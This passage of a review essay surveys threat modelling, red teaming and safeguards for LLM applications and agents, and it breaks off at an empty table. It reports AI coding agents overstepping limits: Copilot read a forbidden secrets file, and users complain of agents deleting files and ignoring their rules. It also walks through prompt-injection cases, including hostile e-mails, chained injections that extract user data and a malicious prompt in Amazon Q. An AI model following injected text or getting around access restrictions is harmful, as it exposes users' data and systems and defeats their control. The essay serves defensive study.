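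*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, divides tampering into two types. Untrusted text can enter at the prompt builder, where the model may take it for an instruction, or at the tool dispatcher, the code that receives the model's request and runs the function. The two need different fixes, with message roles at the prompt builder and checks on arguments and permissions at the dispatcher. A team that records only "tampering with the chatbot" may apply one fix and miss the other.

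Other researchers have changed STRIDE's six threat categories. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) redefines the original six, so that tampering becomes poisoning of data or models, and information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through repeated queries. These definitions suit a company that trains models, but a company that uses another provider's model has little control over its training and could spend most of a two-hour analysis on the provider's problems.

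The model's variability also makes threats harder to rank. Microsoft advises teams to consider a range of possible behaviour, including rare but severe failures. DREAD's reproducibility score is poorly suited to this. An injection that works once in fifty attempts has low reproducibility, but if it is planted in a review of a tent, it gets another attempt whenever a customer asks about that tent.

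### A small company's e-mail and report system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues applied three methods designed for AI systems to the same commercial product. The researchers work at Hamburg University of Technology and the company CREATUM. A local small or medium-sized company provided the product, which reads customer e-mails and writes market reports tailored to each client.

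The data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Three of the processes use an LLM, accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The models help process e-mails and their PDF attachments, check for duplicates, prepare customer records and generate the reports. Anyone who can send the company an e-mail that passes its checks can therefore write part of a model's input, and the same system holds customer profiles and past data.

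To choose the methods, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025. They narrowed 337 results to eight relevant papers and picked three methods, all published in 2024:

- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework groups what needs protecting into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE-based threats and fixes for each group.
- ADMIn, short for "Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input", is organised around those three targets and has a list of known attacks for each.
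- ThreatFinderAI adds elements such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram. Its software helps to find threats by drawing on public catalogues of attacks on AI systems.

The researchers compared the methods only on the parts of the system that use generative AI. Their comparison lists four such processes, although their inventory of the system lists three, along with five incoming and six outgoing data flows. They then matched the threats from each method to the 2025 OWASP list. For each OWASP category, the table shows the parts of the system where each method identified a threat.

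| OWASP category (2025) | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | All 4 processes | All 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | All 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Supply chain | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | All 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | All 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
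| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | PDF processing, report generation | PDF processing, report generation | PDF processing, report generation |

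The AIaaS framework did not identify prompt injection in a system that mainly passes strangers' e-mails to a model. It did flag the incoming e-mails and attachments under poisoning, so a team using it would have examined the right data flows. But the framework has no explicit entry for poisoned data, and the researchers had to derive the threat from STRIDE categories such as tampering during transmission. The natural fix for tampering is to protect the data in transit, which would not stop a customer from sending a malicious PDF.

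This category is also empty partly because of how Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues matched threats to categories. They say they left a category empty whenever the match was unclear. The framework includes evasion attacks, which they describe as manipulating external input to change the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. These attacks are close to prompt injection, and someone matching less strictly might have counted them.

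None of the methods identified supply chain problems, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage or misinformation. For developers, the gaps in output handling and agency are probably the most serious, because they leave out two of the four basic practices. Suppose a PDF contains hidden text that makes the model put a malicious link in a report. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI would both have led the team to ask whether hostile text could reach the model, but not what the dashboard does with the link.

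The scope of the analysis may have contributed to this. Unchecked output causes harm in the program that receives it, but the comparison excluded every process without a model, including the dashboard. There was also no list of known flaws in the system, so an empty row shows that a method raised no such threat, but not that it missed a real vulnerability in the company's product.

### What the company's developers thought

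Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the three analyses and rated each method on seven criteria, such as whether it had identified important threats and whether they would have missed those threats otherwise. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every criterion. All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system.

When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked which threats were most valuable, the developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of data leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". This is some of the more direct evidence on whether builders recognise prompt injection, because the developers had already designed a system that passes customers' e-mails to a model. But it is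 one person's remark, and the others may have valued the finding because it confirmed what they already suspected.

The developers also said that before they could adopt such a method, they would need templates such as checklists, and short training sessions on drawing the diagrams and on the threats themselves. They wanted each threat to have a clear owner and to appear in their existing ticket system. Most of these requests concern the routine around the method. Developers are less likely to address a threat recorded only in a separate document than a ticket with a named owner and a deadline. Microsoft (2026), writing about its own development process, similarly recommends templates, automation and threat modelling done jointly with engineers.

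The ratings are weaker evidence than these comments. The researchers carried out all three analyses and the developers only read about them, so the developers' scores for the effort of regular use are guesses. The report they read included the comparison with the OWASP list, in which ThreatFinderAI had the broadest coverage, and this may have influenced their preference. ThreatFinderAI also needs its own style of diagram, so the researchers had to redraw the system and translate the results back. The developers would not have experienced this extra work by reading the report.

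The study covers one system at one company and did not follow up on whether the team fixed anything. A threat model of a customer-facing agent with write access would probably have given more weight to excessive agency, whatever the method.

### Using a model to draft the threat model

If effort is the main obstacle, a team could have an LLM write the first draft of its threat model. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) proposed a tool for this, developed at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden with an industrial partner. They argue that existing tools require too much manual work and security expertise, and don't cover threats specific to LLMs.

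ThreMoLIA has four components. The first gathers design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, and can add monitoring data once the application is running. A retrieval component picks out the relevant material, and a prompting component combines it with the user's request and standing instructions for threat modelling. The last component checks the result for errors and gives it a "health score". When the application's architecture changes, the tool is supposed to regenerate the threat model for people to review at their next session. This would suit LLM applications, since connecting a new tool or document source can turn a harmless prompt injection into a serious one.

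The 2025 paper was mostly a plan. In an early trial, the researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application, and it output questions about which parts to model and which list of threats to use. They also noted that there was no agreed way to measure how good a threat model is.

A later test avoided this problem by using applications with deliberately planted flaws. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared ThreMoLIA, now running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's free Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE. Two of the researchers work at the telecoms company Ericsson. The test applications were AzureGoat, a cloud system with 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, a mock bank with 63. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but no list of the flaws. An expert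 then counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat listed by the tool described it or the condition that made it possible.

Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the 70 vulnerabilities (56%), and ThreMoLIA's best configuration covered 65 (93%). Microsoft's tool fully covered conventional weaknesses in session management and the browser, but it missed all 10 vulnerabilities in VulnBank's AI customer-support feature, all of which ThreMoLIA found. This is the clearest measured evidence that a standard STRIDE analysis can miss the AI part of an application, although it comes from only one such feature.

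ThreMoLIA also outperformed Microsoft's tool on flaws unrelated to AI. Excluding the 10 AI flaws, ThreMoLIA scored 48 out of 53 on VulnBank, while Microsoft's tool scored 35.

Coverage is a generous measure for a language model, however, because it counts every vulnerability found and subtracts nothing for irrelevant threats. A tool that generates a very long list therefore has an advantage. Adamov and colleagues reply that a threat without a matching flaw can still be valid, and that ThreMoLIA removes invented ones automatically. This partly answers the objection, but a team of seven still has to read the list. The best VulnBank result also merged two configurations. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 flaws with only the diagram, 54 with one additional piece of documentation, and 52 when a second was added.

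The researchers were testing their own tool. Both applications are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included them. The researchers renamed the applications to make them harder to recognise, but the architectures might still be familiar. The test also did not measure how long a developer takes to turn the output into fixes.

### What simulated attacks find

A threat model is a set of predictions about a design, while red teaming, or testing by simulated attack, shows what an attacker can do to the finished product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. Some were standalone models, and others were complete applications such as assistants and plugins.

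The team records each attack in a standard form, called a threat model ontology, which lists the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the system is an assistant that summarises e-mails, and the actor is a scammer who sends an e-mail with a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware on the user's computer. The same form would fit a hostile PDF sent to the small company.

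This approach would help in two ways with what STRIDE leaves out. First, the actor may be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so the red team can consider a chatbot that misleads a customer without any attack. Second, the team starts from possible impacts and works backwards. In the tent shop, it might begin with "a stranger gets a customer's order details" and look for every path that leads there, including the one through the reviews. A group that goes through the diagram element by element has to notice that path while looking at just one element.

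Attacks on complete systems often combine several weaknesses. In one operation, the red team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. It then used an indirect injection to make the model generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Besides the injections, the attack required an application that would execute code from the model and functions that could reach the data. These are the output-handling and agency problems that none of the three methods raised in the small company's system.

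Some of the flaws had nothing to do with the model. One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so an attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server send requests to internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and blocked its network access. A team that thought only about prompts would have missed this flaw. A team relying on one of the three methods might have missed it too, since none of them identified supply chain risks.

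Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that developers must assume a model that receives untrusted input can output anything, including any private information in its input. On a data flow diagram, this means trusting the model's output no more than its least trusted input. The rule is simple enough for a checklist and would have drawn attention to the small company's dashboard.

The red team's account gives lessons from experience but doesn't count how many products had each weakness. Four of its five detailed case studies concern harmful or biased content or misuse of a model, and only the FFmpeg case is a conventional security flaw. The account also doesn't report which products had a threat model beforehand, so it can't show whether threat modelling reduced the number of successful attacks. Microsoft can afford a specialist team, while a small company may have to rely on a few hostile inputs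 in its automated tests.

### How many teams do this

There is no reliable figure for the share of teams that threat-model their LLM features. The closest is from Lakera's *While GenAI Adoption Surges, Report Shows Security Preparedness Lags* (2024), which reports that 22% of 1,000 respondents had adopted threat modelling specific to AI. Lakera sells security products for generative AI, so it has an interest in finding companies unprepared. Only 42% of respondents were actively using generative AI when the survey was conducted in May 2024, so many of the 78% who had not adopted AI-specific threat modelling may have had no LLM feature to model. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) does not update the figure. It is based on 183 responses, some from players of the company's own hacking game, and Lakera acknowledges that the sample is not representative.

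The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. This figure doesn't measure threat modelling by LLM developers, because the process might be a questionnaire sent to a supplier, and the question covers any AI tool an organisation uses, whether or not it builds anything with an LLM.

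General surveys of threat modelling contain little about LLMs, but one result is relevant. *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (Security Compass, 2025), a survey of 130 respondents at North American companies with at least 500 developers, reports that fewer than half of the companies that use threat modelling do so for every release. Security Compass sells threat modelling software, and companies this large might be expected to do better than most. If the tent shop modelled threats to its chatbot only once, when the order tool was read-only, the analysis would not cover the refund tool it added later.

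## Issue trackers and forums: which security problems developers raise

People use forums and issue trackers (lists of bugs and requests attached to software projects) to raise whatever is bothering them, usually because they want it fixed. Many issue trackers are open to the public. Researchers can use these posts to find out which security problems people notice without being prompted by survey questions. The posts are much less useful for working out how common a problem is.

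### How researchers find the relevant posts

In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied complaints about code editors with a built-in LLM, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They collected 1.1 million posts from 29 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Researchers usually filter a collection this large automatically, then read the remaining posts and sort them into categories.

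The simplest way to find posts about security is to search for keywords. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, searched 2.2 million posts about open-source AI projects for words such as "security" and "vulnerability", and about 1% contained one. A small language model they trained to recognise security problems identified them in 14% of the posts. Keyword searches can miss posts that describe a security problem in other words, such as a complaint that an assistant has opened the user's password file. They also pick up irrelevant posts, such as one from a developer who asked how to run a model and pasted in a log file containing the word "vulnerabilities".

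For the code-editor study, Akhond and colleagues filtered posts with a general-purpose LLM, which they prompted to let doubtful cases through. It flagged 3,801 posts. The team checked 100 flagged posts and 100 rejected ones, and found that only 21 of the flagged posts were about a security or privacy problem with an editor. Two researchers then read all 3,801 and, after settling their disagreements, the team kept 446, or 12%. Percentages calculated from the unreviewed posts would have meant very little.

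Missed posts are harder to detect because the filter rejected over a million posts. The researchers read 300 of these and found nothing relevant, but a sample that size cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 1%, or some 10,000 posts. The filter probably missed far fewer, but the count of 446 is still a minimum.

Two people reading the same post may also disagree about whether it is relevant. The two readers agreed on 99.3% of the 3,801 posts, which sounds better than it is, because both rejected almost nine posts in ten. Two people who rejected posts at random at that rate would still agree on about 79%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the chance level and divides it by the most that was possible above that level:

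kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it comes to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

A high kappa shows that the readers applied the same definition, but definitions differ between studies. Nguyen and colleagues counted both attacks and accidental failures as security problems if they harmed a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their most common category, found in 35% of the posts they coded, is incompatibility between files, frameworks and hardware, which most developers would probably call an ordinary bug.

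### Why a tracker may be silent

If an agent project's tracker has no issues about prompt injection, the project may not have the problem, its developers may never have heard of it, or people may have reported it privately.

People who find a serious flaw often avoid the public tracker so that attackers don't learn about it before there is a fix. Public projects on GitHub can turn on a feature that lets anyone report a flaw to the maintainers privately. According to GitHub's guide to managing these reports, accepting one turns it into a draft advisory but does not make it public. A well-run project could therefore receive many private reports while its public tracker shows few security problems.

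A project's rules can also keep a subject out of its records. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, messaging accounts and web browser. Its documentation lists two kinds of vulnerability report as out of scope: exposure to the public internet, and prompt injection that does not get past a security boundary. A guide to OpenClaw's trust model lists "Prompt injection alone proves auth bypass" as a common misreading.

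This rule is defensible. Maintainers who already assume that hostile text can fool the model learn little from another example, and they can do more about a report that the text also escaped the sandbox. But someone who follows the rule will not report an injection that misuses a tool the owner deliberately turned on, even if it does real damage.

Lack of awareness is the hardest explanation to establish, because developers don't ask about risks they have never heard of. The best available evidence is the questions they asked about other topics.

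### What developers asked in 2024

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers*, collected 29,057 questions from OpenAI's developer forum, up to June 2024, and drew a random sample of 2,364. Two annotators developed categories together using 70% of the sample, then labelled the rest independently, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81.

Security and privacy made up 1.5% of the challenges, less than cost (3.6%), limits on how often an application may call the model (3.2%), and developers' promotion of their own products (2.1%). The largest category, at 17%, was connecting a model to an application.

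The security questions were mostly about data leaving the developer's control. People asked whether OpenAI would keep their uploaded files safe, whether calling the model from an internal network could leak data, and how to handle API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer. Prompt injection appears only in the researchers' advice to model providers, not in the questions they cite.

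Some developers did ask how to stop a retrieval chatbot from answering unrelated questions. A visitor who gets the tent shop's chatbot to write software exploits the same weakness. Chen and colleagues classified these questions under prompting techniques, and the developers may well have also seen them as a matter of wording the prompt better.

The forum was probably a poor place to learn about a new kind of attack. Only 9% of posts had an accepted answer, and the average wait for a first reply was at least six days. The forum also served beginners and ordinary ChatGPT users, so the low figure for security may not apply to experienced teams, who could ask a colleague instead.

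### Fixes for software, workarounds for models

Nguyen and colleagues studied posts from people closer to the code. They started from models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and followed links to 8,972 related GitHub projects. Their classifier flagged 312,868 posts as security-related, but about 13% of those they checked were false positives, which suggests around 40,000 in the full set. They removed the false positives from their sample and categorized 753 posts by hand.

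Dependencies, the outside packages that a project relies on, came up in 24% of the coded posts. Problems with what a model generates came up in 11%, and problems with prompts and other model input in 8%. The last group includes prompt injection and images altered to deceive a model. Many of these projects are models or libraries, not finished applications, which may partly explain the emphasis on packages and file formats.

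In the threads about prompts, developers describe some of the faults that break role boundaries. A chat model's input needs markers to show where each speaker's text begins. In one thread, developers reported that the template for an NVIDIA model used the ordinary text "User:" as a marker. Anyone can type that, so an attacker could make part of a message look as if it came from another speaker, including the system. In another thread, users suggested adding the markers only after converting the user's text into tokens, so that a marker typed by a user would remain ordinary text. A parameterised query protects a database in a similar way, but the model may still follow an instruction that is marked with the correct role.

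Other proposed fixes were weaker. Contributors to the LangChain framework added a tool that stops the application when it detects a prompt injection, but users of a different detector found that their detector failed to catch misspelled prompts.

Developers suggested far more solutions to conventional problems than to problems specific to language models. Fixes for dependencies, such as upgrading or replacing a package, appeared in 24% of the posts. Better prompt templates and content filters appeared in 4%, and measures to protect data from a model in under 1%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers treat models as black boxes and work around their flaws. This is a reasonable approach for a team that rents its model from a provider and has little ability to change it.

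Only 320 of the 312,868 posts linked to an entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. This is partly because the definition of security was broad and included problems, such as incompatible file formats, that would not normally get an entry. But discussions can also give an early warning. When attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining software into Ultralytics, a popular AI package, developers noticed something wrong and shared what they found in the package's issue tracker, in a thread that attracted over 150 interactions.

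### OpenClaw: open doors and exposed keys

OpenClaw is a clearer example of an agent, because it can read files, run commands and send messages. It grew very quickly, and *ASTELD* (2026) reports over 360,000 GitHub stars and over three million monthly users. When the project opened to outside contributions, it had no security response team and did not require code review for the skills, or add-ons, that people submitted to its marketplace. In February 2026, the company Koi Security found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious.

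*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined how people discuss OpenClaw's security. The researchers collected over 25,000 posts from 13 subreddits, published between January and July 2026. Two LLMs filtered the posts independently, and human readers kept 162 of the 1,218 that both flagged. The researchers also collected 358 security-labeled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub tracker and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem. Agreement (kappa) was 0.88 for the Reddit posts and 0.91 for the issues.

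Besides the 180 issues, the public record includes published advisories. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* found 602 of them for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 May 2026.

The researchers used the CWE catalogue to label each report with every type of flaw it described. They then sorted the resulting 521 labels into eight groups.

| Group | Labels | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
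| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An interface without a proper login, or an agent with overly broad permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files that show up in replies, logs or dashboards |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside content that steers the model or runs as code |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A malicious skill that runs with the agent's rights |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Passwords and keys in plain text files |
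| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service that strangers can reach from the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | An agent that retries a failed task all night, at the owner's expense |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | No record of what the agent did |

The table shows shares of labels rather than posts. Reddit accounted for fewer than half of the reports but 63% of the labels, because its posts often listed several problems. The table therefore reflects the worries of people who run OpenClaw more than the bugs its maintainers handle.

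Akhond and colleagues don't count prompt injection separately. They put it in the injection group with older flaws, such as failing to check a form field, so it accounts for at most 87 labels. Reddit users mostly wrote about hostile emails, web pages and documents, while the GitHub issues more often concerned ordinary input checking. Exposure and secrets together have 131 labels. The researchers don't count weak defaults separately either, but describe them mainly under access, the largest group.

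The problems often appear together. One Reddit post described an interface open to anyone, a disabled sandbox, passwords in plain text and no log of the agent's actions. An attacker who finds that interface doesn't need prompt injection. Even if the owner closes it, a hostile email can still reach the model, and it can do more harm because the sandbox is disabled and the passwords are readable. Safer defaults therefore also limit the damage from injection.

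The researchers found 543 suggestions for defences in comments on the Reddit posts. Restricting the agent's access made up 27%, isolating it from the rest of the computer 17%, monitoring 14%, and distrusting or vetting skills 12%. Managing credentials, requiring human approval and limiting network exposure made up about 10% each. One commenter gave the agent its own GitHub key, which only allowed it to propose code changes. None of the seven groups is specifically about checking the model's output before another program uses it.

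Of the 180 GitHub issues, 137 were closed when the researchers collected them. Closed issues were not necessarily fixed, since maintainers also close duplicates and reports they reject. The researchers did not count merged fixes, but they describe a few. One improved the logging after a report that poor records made prompt injection hard to detect and analyse. Another made pending actions visible in the control panel and required explicit approval.

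OpenClaw's maintainers know about prompt injection. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the software puts markers around text from outside sources to label it as untrusted. The model may still ignore the markers. The documentation also advises owners who use smaller models to choose read-only tools, strong sandboxing and strict lists of what the agent may do. Owners therefore have to set up some of the most dependable defences themselves, and they may never read the advice.

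### What complaints about code editors reveal

Most people who post about OpenClaw on Reddit run the agent but did not build it. Posts about code editors likewise come mostly from customers of Cursor or GitHub Copilot. These customers write software, but their complaints are indirect evidence of the choices the products' makers made.

Of the 446 posts in the code-editor study, 297 raised security issues and 194 raised privacy issues, with 45 raising both. Akhond and colleagues identified 32 issues and grouped them into ten categories, and a post could belong to more than one category.

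| Category | Share of security posts | Share of privacy posts |
|---|---|---|
| Changing, deleting or reading files without permission | 43.1% | – |
| Harm to live systems, or manipulation of the agent | 23.9% | – |
| Generating unsafe code | 18.2% | – |
| Ignoring the user's rules | 16.5% | – |
| Risks from connected tools | 4.7% | – |
| Unclear data practices | – | 45.9% |
| Accessing private data without permission | – | 23.7% |
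| Keeping or exposing private data | – | 15.5% |
| Sending or collecting data without consent | – | 11.9% |
| Mixing up users, projects or conversations | – | 8.8% |

The researchers attributed seven of the ten categories to the design of the editor, two to the model, and one to both. The distinction matters for file access because the editor's own code opens the files, so it could refuse every request from the model for a file on the user's forbidden list. One Cursor user complained that the agent got around such a list by using its general access to the file system. If so, Cursor's makers had enforced the list for one way of reaching the files but not for another.

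The researchers reproduced a similar failure. They told GitHub Copilot not to access a file containing passwords and keys, then asked it to fix a database connection. After two rounds of debugging, it read the file and tried to change it. No attacker was involved, but a hostile instruction in a web page or a code comment could exploit the same weakness. The test is stronger evidence than the posts alone, which often lack enough detail to establish what went wrong.

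Prompt injection appeared in 2.7% of the security posts, or about eight. One of these posters described how somebody had slipped a malicious prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant, through a proposed change on GitHub. The prompt, which told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud systems, reached a release. This suggests that the project's review process did not account for English text being able to do as much damage as code.

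Some posts about connected tools also describe a form of injection, in which a malicious MCP server hides instructions in what it sends to the model. Even if every post in that category counted, injection would account for only about 7% of the security posts, compared with 28% for complaints about deleted files or other destructive actions. But people notice a missing folder immediately, while an injection that copies a key may leave no visible trace, so the share of posts can't show how often injection happened.

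Popularity affects the counts too. Cursor appeared in 130 posts, more than any other editor, but it was also among the most discussed editors on Reddit. The figures don't show that it was less safe than its competitors.

The researchers found practical advice in 1,318 comments and sorted it into 13 strategies. The most common was tightening the editor's settings (345 comments), followed by reviewing generated code by hand (239), using version control (232), protecting sensitive files (143), sandboxing (105) and running a model locally (94). The less common strategies were checking the employer's rules, consulting the vendor, reading the documentation, keeping the contexts of different projects separate, turning off data collection, monitoring extensions and keeping logs.

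The most popular advice relies on the editor following the user's rules, but one in six security posts complained that it had ignored them. Version control can restore deleted code but can't undo the leak of a password. A sandbox, or a separate user account without access to the sensitive files, is more dependable because the operating system enforces the limit even if the editor doesn't. Many customers recommend adding their own safeguards, which suggests that they don't trust the built-in ones, although people whose editor has never caused trouble have little reason to post.

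## Code repositories: permissions, safeguards and tests in agent projects

A project's code shows which safeguards the team built, including those that nobody complains about because they work. Many agent projects publish their code on GitHub, along with configuration files, documentation and tests, so researchers can look for the same features in hundreds of them. Such a review misses private products and dashboard settings, and it rarely shows whether a safeguard would stop an attack.

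### A review of 157 agent projects

The most detailed evidence on safeguards comes from Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent" and "browser agent", and added projects from curated lists. The searches returned 5,852 hits, including duplicates. To qualify, a project needed at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough sign of popularity) and a program that someone could run. It also had to use an LLM and let the model act, for instance by running shell commands, editing files or controlling a browser. The final set has 157 projects, as they stood around May 2026.

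Seventy-two of the projects are coding assistants or agents that automate software work. Another 31 are personal assistants, 21 do research, 19 operate a browser or computer, and 14 serve a particular field. Few are likely to resemble the tent shop's chatbot, and most have more dangerous tools.

The reviewers read each project's documentation, code, configuration and tests, and recorded what they found in four layers:

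- Execution surfaces are the places where someone can start the agent or where the agent can act, such as a chat window, a command line or a file system.
- Safeguards are mechanisms that restrict, check or monitor its actions.
- Testing artefacts include tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks.
- Risk scenarios are paths along which untrusted text or the agent's own behaviour could reach something sensitive.

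Every label had to be based on something in the repository. A label means that a mechanism is visible, not that it works, so a sandbox setting counts even if it has a flaw or most users leave it off. Similarly, Dai and colleagues describe the risk scenarios as situations that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

An LLM helped find and summarise candidate evidence, which people then verified. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion. They were still developing the categories, so they did not calculate how often they had agreed, and there is no kappa to compare with those of the forum studies. Another team might arrive at somewhat different counts.

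### Six kinds of safeguard

Approval and authorisation controls require explicit permission before a powerful action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an approval policy determines when the user has to approve a shell command. This category is broader than the approval steps discussed so far because it also includes login checks. Cherry Studio, a desktop assistant, is included partly because it requires an access token for sensitive parts of its local API.

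Sandboxing limits the damage an action can do once it runs. OpenHands, a software development agent, runs commands in a sandbox, separate from its stored workspace state.

Permission policies specify in advance which tools, files or commands an agent may use. MaxKB, a platform for building agents, assigns particular permissions to access tokens and filters the tools available through those tokens. Such a policy works without anyone monitoring the agent, but its author has to foresee which actions the agent will need.

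Secret management keeps passwords and keys away from the logs, the programs that the agent starts and the model, which could leak any key in its input. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, removes secrets from its logs and cleans up the environment variables (settings that one program passes to another) for its tools.

Extension registration requires a project to list the plugins and MCP servers that add new tools. The list lets a reviewer see which tools the model can call, which is otherwise hard to establish when users add tools after release. The list alone does not restrict what the model can do. Goose, an agent built around MCP extensions, combines such a list with permission and confirmation checks.

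Domain limits restrict which websites a browser agent can visit or send data to. The project Browser Use has lists of allowed and prohibited domains, can block private network addresses, and checks which files the agent may upload. If a hostile page contains instructions to send a customer's details to the attacker's website, the limits block the request even if the model follows the instructions. They do not help if the attacker can collect the details from a permitted site, for example through a public comment form.

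Dai and colleagues counted each safeguard among the projects that faced a problem it could address, so the totals differ from row to row.

| Safeguard | Projects facing the problem | Projects with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and authorisation | 152 with overlapping routes to similar powers | 142 (93.4%) |
| Sandboxing | 153 where the agent could reach files outside its workspace | 107 (69.9%) |
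| Permission policy | 148 where the agent can run commands | 98 (66.2%) |
| Secret management | 155 whose configuration could expose credentials | 99 (63.9%) |
| Extension registration | 144 that need to control plugins or MCP servers | 105 (72.9%) |
| Domain limits | 119 that use browser sessions | 87 (73.1%) |

User approval is by far the most common safeguard. It also depends most on the user, and people who supervise agents often approve requests without reading them. Around three in ten projects with file access have no visible sandbox as a backup.

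### How a guarded action gets a second route

Even a careful user can approve only the requests that reach them. Suppose the tent shop gives its chatbot a refund tool. When the model requests a refund, the chat code queues the request, and a staff member must press a button before the code calls the payment function. So far the approval step works as intended.

A few months later, the shop connects the same assistant to its mailbox to answer complaints overnight. Nobody is there to press the button, so a developer lets the overnight program call the payment function directly. The developer may not see this as removing a safeguard, since the chat code hasn't changed. But an attacker no longer needs to get past the staff member. They can email an instruction to refund their order, and the program will pay if the model follows it.

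A reviewer of the shop's repository would find the queue, the button, and perhaps a test that the button works. They would correctly record that the project has an approval control and count it among the 142. They would record the same thing if the overnight program didn't exist. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to trace every piece of code that can call the payment function, including code that a plugin adds later.

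The remedy is to move the check into the payment function. If that function rejects any refund without a recorded staff approval, the overnight program and any route added later can only add requests to the queue. Dai and colleagues recommend this general approach of attaching each control to the action or asset it protects rather than to the interface through which requests arrive. They also recommend a test that fails when someone removes the control. For the shop, the test would request an unapproved refund through every route and check that each request is rejected.

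In 123 of the 157 projects, the reviewers recorded that an action checked in one mode might be available through another route, such as an automatic mode, a setup script or a programming interface. Of these, 114 had approval controls somewhere. A stark case is hexstrike-ai, where a request to the programming interface can reach the host computer's shell without a login, and where the reviewers found no sandbox.

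### Why another study found far fewer approval steps

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) looked at 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. Only 37.2% had code that waits for a person's approval before running a tool. This seems hard to reconcile with the 93.4% figure.

Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. Majeed and colleagues counted only a blocking step directly before tool execution, while Dai and colleagues counted any visible grant, including a login. The 37.2% figure is therefore closer to a measure of what most people would call an approval step, but it doesn't show that the step covers every route to the tool.

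The samples also differ. Majeed and colleagues ran 46 search queries on GitHub and accepted projects with as few as ten stars. GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into applications, servers and other material. It correctly classified 65 of 68 repositories that people had already labelled. A second LLM-assisted process recorded the features of each application. Smaller projects may have fewer safeguards, although neither study tests this.

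MCP doesn't specify an approval step, so each team has to decide whether to include one. In NextChat, a chat application, the code that receives the model's request logs it and runs the tool. In ChatMCP, the same kind of request opens a dialogue box that the user can close only by allowing or cancelling the action. The dialogue box takes only a few lines of code, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for leaving it out.

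Other forms of oversight were more common. Logging appeared in 90.8% of the applications, and 77.2% let users turn individual servers or tools on and off. Users can block tools they don't need by turning them off, but once a tool is on, the model can call it in response to a customer's question or a review planted by an attacker. An application that only searches public web pages may not need approval, and the study did not assess the danger posed by tools that could run without it.

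### Whether products enforce the user's answer

An approval setting is useful only if the product enforces it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents are closed-source, so the researchers tested them from the outside in May and June 2026. They gave each chatbot access to a test email account and each desktop agent access to a local folder. They then asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting an email, repeated the requests under every available setting, withdrew the permission and tried again.

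| Agent | How it handled permission | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
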